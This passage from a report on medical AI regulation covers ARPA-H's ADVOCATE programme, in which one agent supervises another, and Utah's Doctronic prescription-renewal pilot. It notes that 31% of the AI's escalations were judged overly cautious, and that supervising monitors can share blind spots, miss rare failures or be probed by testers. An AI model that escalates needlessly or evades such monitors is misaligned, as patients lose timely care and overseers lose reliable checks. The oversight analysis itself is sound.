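| Narrow, many patients | Ranks everyone on the unit by risk of getting worse | Decides | IIa–IIb |
| Broad, one patient | Combines notes, test results and vital signs to suggest diagnoses | Decides or watches | IIa–III |
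| Broad, many patients | Flags problems across the unit and proposes a task list for each patient | Decides or watches | IIa–III |
| Orchestrating | Activates other software, alerts staff and starts tests | Watches, or has no role in individual decisions | Current rules don't fit |

Ranking patients raises a question of fairness, because software that moves one patient up the list for the last free bed moves another down. Freyer and colleagues found no approved broad system for intensive care. They name a commercial assistant, Glass Health, which they think would count as a medical device in the EU but lacks the necessary approval.

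Current device law could cover the first four types, although it doesn't suit the broad ones well. For an orchestrating system, Freyer and colleagues propose that regulators approve the medical components separately and then consider how they work together. Developers would test broad systems on stored data first, then in simulations and supervised use, and the systems would gain autonomy in stages.

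The framework is less useful for deciding how strict oversight should be. Freyer and colleagues expect the first four types to all fall into US risk class II, so a broader system wouldn't automatically be in a stricter class. They also write that oversight should increase with capability, yet clinicians check fewer individual decisions as the systems become more capable.

They suggest filling that gap with agentic oversight, in which one LLM system supervises another. An independent supervisor would monitor the orchestrating system's decisions and intervene when one looked unsafe. If the supervisor missed an error or stopped a good decision, the hospital would need a record of what happened, someone responsible for dealing with it, and a way for a person to take over.

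As with g-AMIE's guardrail, the supervising system may make the same mistakes as the one it supervises. Building the two systems independently should make this less likely, but how much less has to be measured.

### Testing tools to work without a checker

Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, would rely much less on clinicians to catch errors. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2025) argues that they are poorly prepared for the job and that policymakers should stop assuming otherwise. By contrast, the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to BMJ Future Health (2026).

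Price also argues that requiring specialists to check a tool's answers can limit access. He told Michigan Law that if a tool does an ophthalmologist's work but needs an ophthalmologist to check its answers, "you just lost the value of the tool." Clinics without an eye specialist need the tool more than clinics that have one, but they can't use it under such a requirement.

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes a proposal by Price. Developers would test AI with minimal help from clinicians, in conditions resembling a clinic with little medical expertise, and the FDA would consider the results when deciding whether to approve it. Experts would then audit random samples of the AI's work. Until tools tested this way exist, Price wants hospitals to give clinicians a clear, limited role, because explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different job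 from checking that it is right.

Some evidence suggests that adding a clinician can make results worse. Medical Economics reports on a 2026 opinion article in *JAMA* that cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI improved results when people alone did better than AI, but worsened them when AI alone did better. A hospital can act on this for a narrow tool if it knows whether the clinician or the tool does the task better. With a general assistant, the answer could change from one question to the next.

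The audits are the weak point in Price's scheme. Price (2026) acknowledges in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed and that normal reporting does not cover some problems, such as worse performance for one group of patients. Random samples can also miss a failure confined to one function.

Suppose a system has 20 functions, one of which makes up 1% of its work and goes wrong 10% of the time. Auditors who check 300 random outputs will see about three from that function, which gives them a 27% chance of seeing an error in it. If they check 15 outputs from each function instead, the total is still 300, but the chance rises to 79%. Auditing by function is therefore better at catching errors in rarely used functions, but someone first has to list the functions, which is hard for a system that answers any question.

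Without a reviewing clinician, responsibility would fall mainly on the developer and the clinic that chose the tool, as it does with autonomous eye screening.

### One agent supervising another

A supervising agent could check every output instead of a sample. The US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is funding a test of this idea in its ADVOCATE programme for heart disease. The programme's call for bids, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), describes one agent that cares for patients and a second that supervises it. Either may consist of several agents, but the programme doesn't require one agent per task, which is the arrangement Klang and colleagues used in their experiment.

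A clinician would prescribe the heart agent to a patient with heart failure or a previous heart attack. It would answer questions, suggest diagnoses, give advice on diet and exercise, and change some prescriptions by itself. This role is broad but deliberately limited to one disease area. In Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the programme, says that "The FDA cannot authorize an AI doctor" but can authorise technology that improves outcomes for patients with heart failure.

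The supervising agent would assess the risk and uncertainty of each output and either let it proceed or send it to a clinician. If the heart agent's reasoning deteriorated, the supervisor would stop the agent and switch it to a safe mode. ARPA-H wants the supervisor to work for other diseases too, and intends to have the FDA qualify it as a tool for evaluating devices.

ARPA-H has since chosen three teams to build heart agents and a Stanford team to build the supervisor. One of the three, UpDoc, which makes the insulin app, plans to use a rules system built by clinicians to check each proposed action against approved protocols. Stanford's supervisor will filter out unusual cases, apply fixed rules and then use a more expensive research agent to audit individual claims.

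By the end of the second year, ARPA-H wants the heart agent's serious error rate to be below 3% and the supervisor to judge the agent's accuracy correctly more than 95% of the time. Suppose the heart agent produces 10,000 outputs, 3% of them seriously wrong, and the supervisor judges 95% of both good and bad outputs correctly. The result would be:

- serious errors caught: 300 × 0.95 = 285
- serious errors that reach patients: 300 − 285 = 15
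- good outputs sent to a clinician unnecessarily: 9,700 × 0.05 = 485

Clinicians would review 770 outputs instead of 10,000. But nearly two-thirds of those would be fine, and reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start to approve cases too quickly.

The figure of 15 errors could also be far too low because, as with g-AMIE's guardrail, overall accuracy doesn't show what share of the errors the supervisor misses. If the supervisor caught only half of the 300 serious errors, 150 would reach patients. ARPA-H requires the two agents to be trained independently to reduce shared mistakes. But it also excludes bids that would build a foundation model from scratch, so separate teams could still start from the same model.

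John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Fierce Healthcare that autonomous heart care "without clear physician oversight" raises serious safety concerns. ARPA-H expects the participating health systems to require clinician approval in high-risk situations. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, an outside evaluator, will assess the agents, and the best ones will be compared with usual care in randomised studies. There are no results yet, so the argument for a supervising agent is still based on its design.

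### Errors in the hand-over between agents

Suppose one agent records a heart patient's weight at home and another adjusts her water tablets. She gains 4 pounds, but the first agent sends only the number 4, and the second interprets it as kilograms, more than twice the real gain. The second agent follows its protocol and raises the dose. She becomes dehydrated and faints, even though each agent may have passed its own tests.

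If one company sold both agents as a single product, that company would naturally answer for the error. If a hospital connected products from two companies, each company can say its agent worked as specified, and the hospital would have to explain why nobody tested the connection. Freyer and colleagues expect liability in such systems to be especially hard to divide, but they consider the hospital responsible for how it configures and monitors them. *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research*, a primer for clinicians, notes that the clinically relevant agent may be the whole system rather than any single part. On that view, someone has to test the whole system and answer for it.

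ADVOCATE could face this problem because different organisations are building the heart agents and the supervisor, and health systems will adapt them to their own clinics. ARPA-H requires audit logs, a shared communication protocol and named teams for managing risks. The logs should show that the message contained a 4 with no unit, but not whose job it was to notice the missing unit. The contracts could settle that in advance by making one organisation responsible for each connection. That organisation could compensate the patient first and then recover money from the others.

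Hand-overs between agents are fairly easy to test because the number, unit, date and patient should be the same on both sides. A program can check thousands of test messages, and the receiving agent can reject any message that lacks a unit. The hand-over from the supervisor to a clinician is harder to secure. If the supervisor flags a dangerous dose at 2 a.m. and nobody opens the alert until morning, the software may have worked correctly, and the hospital would be accountable for its staffing.

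### What a broad system can do that narrow tools can't

These schemes are needed because a collection of narrow tools can't do all the work of a system that handles many tasks. Suppose a patient has heart failure, kidney disease and painful arthritis. A tool that treats only arthritis might reasonably suggest ibuprofen, which can make both of her other conditions worse. A system with her full record could recognise the conflict and suggest something else. A narrow interaction checker could also catch this well-known conflict, but not a problem that appears only when someone combines her symptoms, recent test results and a comment in an old clinic note.

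Gilbert and Kather give the example of a single general model that could interpret a colorectal cancer patient's endoscopy video, pathology slides and health record. AEI's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* argues that AI built into record systems could find connections that clinicians would otherwise miss. It warns that the FDA might regulate such tools as devices just because they combine complex information from different sources.

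A general system also helps before anyone knows what is wrong. A patient who feels tired and short of breath can't tell whether she needs a heart tool, a lung tool or a test for anaemia. A system such as AMIE can ask about all three possibilities in one conversation. This matters most where there is no specialist to ask, and ARPA-H says nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist.

In EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, Whyte argues that medicine is more than a collection of tasks. He is defending human judgement, but his point also counts against dividing all of a patient's care among narrow tools.

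The ability to handle combinations of conditions is also one of the hardest to test. Twenty conditions form 190 possible pairs, and showing an error rate below about 1% for each pair would take 57,000 error-free cases in total. Testing combinations of three would take more. Narrow tools don't remove this problem, because somebody still has to combine their advice. Without a broad system, that is usually a busy doctor or the patient.

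## Utah's prescription-renewal pilot from contract to results

In October 2025, Utah signed an agreement that let AI from Doctronic, a New York startup, decide whether to renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. Renewal looks like work that a narrow tool could take over from a busy doctor, because someone has already chosen the drug and dose and the only question is whether the patient should keep taking it.

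The pilot's contract is between Doctronic, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs a state programme that temporarily relaxes rules for AI companies, and the Division of Professional Licensing, which disciplines doctors. It is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, but all the parties signed it. The last party signed on 24 October 2025, and the agreement ran for 12 months from that date. The state announced it on 6 January 2026 in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. The service had started in December, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, so more than a month of the term had passed before the first renewal.

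### What the AI may do

Doctronic's AI is allowed to renew a Utah resident's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The drug must be on a closed list of 192, which includes statins, contraceptives, antidepressants and blood thinners. After a limited number of renewals, which the agreement doesn't specify, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

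The tool is narrow because it was assigned a single task, renewing prescriptions. Doctronic proposed a system of several AI agents for renewals, and it also runs a general health assistant that had handled more than 14 million chats when the company applied. The agreement protects only the renewals, so ordinary law still applies to everything else on the company's website. Doctronic promised to have an LLM review every conversation and to correct any that strayed from the task.

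The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports on its pilot page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that outside testers found possible weaknesses when they attacked the system. The Office concluded that typical users were unlikely to be harmed and that hard stops prevented unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. With a hard stop, someone who gets the model to approve an opioid still shouldn't be able to obtain it.

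Utah could waive only its own rules. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

### One renewal, step by step

Suppose a woman in rural Utah is running out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug on the list. She opens a free account and acknowledges a notice that she is dealing with generative AI and can complain to the state. An outside service verifies her identity. She then photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches her identity. If this fails, the software directs her to email technical support rather than a doctor.

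Next, the software checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If her doctor has recently changed the dose, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah. Otherwise the AI asks her why she takes lisinopril, how well it works, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or new allergies. It also asks about her other medicines and any laboratory tests she was supposed to have.

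If the patient's answers fit the guidelines, the AI approves the renewal. It must escalate the case to a physician if it finds conflicting information or signs of a complication, or if the case is more complex than its threshold allows. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

Most of these checks depend on what the patient remembers and chooses to report. Surescripts can show that she collected her tablets, but not that her last blood test was abnormal. Once physicians stop reviewing renewals in advance, the pharmacist will be the only professional certain to see the prescription before she takes the tablets.

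### How the physicians' checks decrease

Under the agreement, licensed physicians review every renewal decision for the first 250 patients before anything goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month, and the company analyses escalated cases every quarter.

Press accounts differ, including those from HLTH (2026) and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

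| Account | Phase one | Phase two | Phase three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | First 250 patients, before release | Next 1,000 patients, all reviewed afterwards | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Becker's Hospital Review | First 250 prescriptions in each class of drug | Autonomous | Not mentioned |
| HLTH | First 250 refills | 10% of cases | Random audits |
| Fierce Healthcare | All cases | 10% of cases | Random sampling |

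The list has nine classes of drug, so the Becker's version would require physicians to check 2,250 prescriptions in advance. The other two press versions would reduce phase two to about a tenth of the review that the agreement requires. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (April 2026) describes the phases much as the agreement does. Fierce Healthcare's account is from August and could reflect a later change, but the state doesn't appear to have published one.

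The agreement also sets no minimum scores for what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI. The state says the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two, but without a number, officials might disagree about whether 85% agreement is enough.

### Who answers for a bad renewal

Doctronic is "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining the service. A patient harmed by the AI can still pursue any legal remedy against the company, and the company must hold the Office and the Division harmless from claims arising from its work.

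Doctronic's own terms of service were much less generous. They stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At the $4 per renewal that Becker's reported, the cap for most patients would have been $200. Doctronic had malpractice insurance, but that is of little use to a patient if the terms she accepted block her claim. In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to the malpractice clause and proposed removing it and lifting the cap for renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the medical board, lists updated terms "to clarify liability" among the improvements to the pilot.

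Under the agreement's most unusual term, a physician who works for Doctronic can be the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI authorised. The Division agreed not to discipline her for this, provided that she only supplies her name and doesn't deal directly with the patient or another health care provider.

The name on an ordinary prescription identifies the person who made the decision and whose licence is at risk if it was reckless. The physician named on an autonomous AI renewal may never have heard of the patient. It is fair to protect her from liability for a decision she didn't make, but no one else's licence is at risk in her place. The AI has no licence to suspend, so the state's main sanction is to end the agreement, which the Office can do at any time and for any reason. That would stop the service for every patient, so the state is unlikely to do it over one careless renewal.

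The waiver covers professional discipline, not lawsuits. An injured patient could still sue the named physician, who would presumably answer that she made no decision about the case. The waiver probably doesn't cover a careless approval in phase one, because a physician who reviews and approves a renewal has done more than let her name be used. Individual physicians therefore remain accountable for roughly as long as they review renewals in advance, and that accountability largely disappears once the AI's mistakes can reach patients unchecked.

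Under the condition about other health care providers, the named prescriber may lose her protection for a case if she takes a call from a pharmacist who is worried about it. This makes some sense, because she then knows about a specific problem, but it also gives her a reason to let someone else take the call.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes a commentary in which Stanford law professor Michelle Mello called the contract murky about Doctronic's accountability if prescribing errors injure patients. Utah lists her as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group.

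### The results of May 2026

In May the state published results from the first five months. The table uses the published percentages to show what would happen, on average, to 1,000 requests.

| Outcome | Published share | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 720 |
| First physician agreed | 91% of recommendations | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, but a second found the renewal appropriate | 6% of recommendations | 43 |
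| Neither physician found the renewal appropriate on the information available | 3% of recommendations | 22 |
| AI escalated the case | 28% of requests | 280 |
| Physician agreed with the escalation | 69% of escalations | 193 |
| Physician found the escalation overly cautious | 31% of escalations | 87 |

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. They may have been honest, but their employer needed good results to reach the next phase.

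The published accounts don't include the number of cases, so the percentages are hard to interpret. If the AI had recommended 200 renewals, 91% agreement would be compatible with a true rate from about 86% to 94%. With 50 recommendations, the range would be about 80% to 96%. The pilot was still in phase one, so it had probably served no more than 250 patients, though some renewed several prescriptions.

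The 97% figure combines the first two rows of physician agreement, and it sounds better than it is. A second physician looked only at cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the total but never lower it. If second physicians had approved these cases as readily as first physicians approved the whole set, the combined figure would have been:

1 − 0.09 × 0.09 ≈ 0.992, or 99.2%.

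Second physicians approved only about two-thirds of the renewals that had worried the first physician. These cases were therefore more doubtful than average, even if the state is right to attribute some of the difference to ordinary disagreement between doctors. To measure that disagreement properly, second physicians would also have to review a sample of the renewals that the first had approved. The state claims in its slides that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, but the published figures aren't enough to check this.

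Agreement also has a narrow meaning because the physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI didn't ask a patient taking a blood thinner about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, the reviewing physician might never learn of them and could agree with the AI on a dangerous renewal.

The escalations suggest that the system is cautious. The Office welcomed that caution and said it wasn't rushing to change it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, which would help patients who faced needless delays. But if Doctronic loosens the system after phase one, the phase-one results will come from a more cautious tool than the one that later works without advance review.

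### What 250 patients can show

If physicians had found no unsafe recommendations among 250 patients, the rule of three would put the true rate below about 3/250, or 1.2%. At that rate, a service with 10,000 patients a year could make unsafe recommendations for 120 of them. In phase one, physicians questioned 9% of the AI's recommendations, so this bound applies only to a narrower category of error, such as renewals that would have caused serious harm.

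The evidence on any one kind of drug is much weaker. An even split would give each class about 28 patients, and 28 cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of almost 11%. Each drug would have only one or two patients. Some evidence carries over from one drug to another, but a good record with antihistamines is little evidence that the AI recognises a patient who should stop taking a blood thinner.

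After about three months, the Office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the cases in which its AI and clinicians disagreed as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk". These results reflect both the AI and the physician's review, because in phase one the physician can stop a bad renewal. The 1,000 patients in phase two would provide a better test of the AI, and zero errors would reduce the upper bound on its error rate to 0.3%. But physicians would find any mistakes only after the prescription had reached the pharmacy.

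### How routine renewal is

In its proposal, Doctronic called renewals "largely routine" and pointed out that clinicians often approve them without speaking to the patient. That is true of many drugs on the list. Someone who takes cetirizine for hay fever or a standard dose of vitamin D rarely needs a medical reassessment every three months.

The Office goes further in its memo and describes the list as excluding drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. It does leave out some of the hardest cases, including warfarin, lithium and methotrexate. But it includes levothyroxine, which usually calls for regular thyroid tests, and metformin, which calls for kidney tests. Spironolactone can raise potassium to dangerous levels, and long-term use of hydroxychloroquine requires eye examinations because the drug can damage the retina. Ketorolac is an even stranger choice, since US labelling limits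 the tablets to five days of use and the shortest renewal is 30 days. (The list doesn't specify the form, and ketorolac also comes as eye drops.)

The memo itself undermines the claim. After public criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, the Office proposed extra safeguards for several drugs on the list:

- Flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, would come off the list.
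- Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting, would require questions about bleeding before each refill, a physician visit at about day 90, reviews twice a year and current laboratory results.
- Chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90.
- Long-term prednisone would require a physician visit at day 60 and then every quarter, and the AI could not renew short courses of steroids at all.

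These rules are sensible, but they show that the renewal decision depends heavily on the drug. They also leave a gap, because the memo doesn't mention ticagrelor, which is on the list in the same class as clopidogrel.

The pilot's task is narrow because the AI may take only one action, but that action requires knowledge of a large part of general medicine. A supervisor can easily verify that the AI renewed a listed drug at the same dose for 90 days, while checking whether the patient should still be taking the drug is much closer to supervising a general assistant.

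### The medical board's objection

The state's medical board learned of the pilot only after it had launched. In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that patients who refill without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

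The state refused the next day. The heads of the Office and the Division replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician still checked every renewal. They said the board's role was advisory and suggested that such letters should come from public meetings. They also invited the board to examine the pilot's data and future proposals.

The reply is more convincing as a case against stopping phase one than as a defense of the later phases. Physician review is a reasonable, if imperfect, safeguard for now, but the plan is to remove it. The board's claim is also too broad. Many doctors renew prescriptions in bulk with little individual review, so requiring a full reassessment each time would hold the AI to a standard that doctors often don't meet.

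The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, argued in June that agreement between the AI and reviewing physicians doesn't by itself show that the AI is safe to work independently. It wanted no reduction in physician review until there was independent, peer-reviewed evidence on missed problems, medication errors, and wrongful approvals and denials, and until it was clear who would be responsible for harm.

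The college's standard is demanding, and delay can also harm patients. The Office cites estimates that about 125,000 Americans die each year in connection with not taking their medicines as prescribed. Easier renewals could prevent some of those deaths, but patients also miss medicines because they forget, dislike the side effects or can't pay. The Office acknowledged on its pilot page that it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. A comparison with patients who renew in the usual way would help settle the argument, but the agreement's phases don't include one.

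### Access to health records

Critics also objected that the AI decides without seeing the patient's full health record. For the woman taking lisinopril, the record might reveal failing kidneys or a pregnancy, either of which could make the drug unsafe. The Office considered three options in its memo:

- Option A would require either the patient's record or a free video appointment with a Doctronic clinician before the AI could renew anything.
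- Option B would have the company recommend one of these and record the reason if the patient declined both.
- Option C would leave the pilot as it was.

The Office chose option B. It argued that emergency doctors and telehealth companies often prescribe without full records, and that Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills based on dispensing history. It also feared that option A would exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

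The comparison with emergency refills is fairly weak, as the Office partly accepts. A pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and may know her, and an emergency refill is meant to cover a short gap. The Office also concedes that past records matter most in long-term treatment.

Option A might exclude fewer people than the Office fears, because a patient without records could still take the free appointment. It would shut out only patients who would neither provide records nor take the appointment, or who couldn't manage a video call. The Office also cites physician review in phase one as a reason not to require records, but that review is temporary. Option B is defensible while physicians check every case, but the case for option A strengthens once they stop. The state's slides mention "improved" record requirements, but it is unclear from them which option took effect.

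### After the first 12 months

The agreement's term ended in October 2026. Doctronic could request one extension of up to 12 months, but public records don't show whether it did or whether the Office agreed. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported on 4 November that the state had kept the programme after the board's protest and removed two drugs from it, but didn't mention an extension. Without an extension, Doctronic would have lost its protection from enforcement and owed the state a final report by late November, covering any harm to users, complaints and legal action.

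The pilot was still in phase one in August, according to Fierce Healthcare. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, also says that a doctor had to approve every renewal. No public evidence shows that the AI ever renewed a prescription without a physician's approval, although early headlines said it did. Perhaps the pilot stayed in phase one because fewer than 250 patients had used the service, or because the state held it back. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies to publish the current phase and the date of each change, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*, so a full public report should show whether the pilot has moved past phase one.

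The state had started an independent review of the pilot by August, but no findings appear to be public. The review matters because nearly all the evidence so far comes from Doctronic. Ideally, outside physicians would interview some of the patients, since reading the AI's notes would not reveal questions it failed to ask.

Utah has approved a second renewal tool. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes software from August AI that can renew stable adults' prescriptions for non-controlled drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days and also screens these patients for suicidal thoughts. HealthDay reports that August AI needs written approval from regulators before it can reduce human oversight. Doctronic's agreement does not include this requirement.
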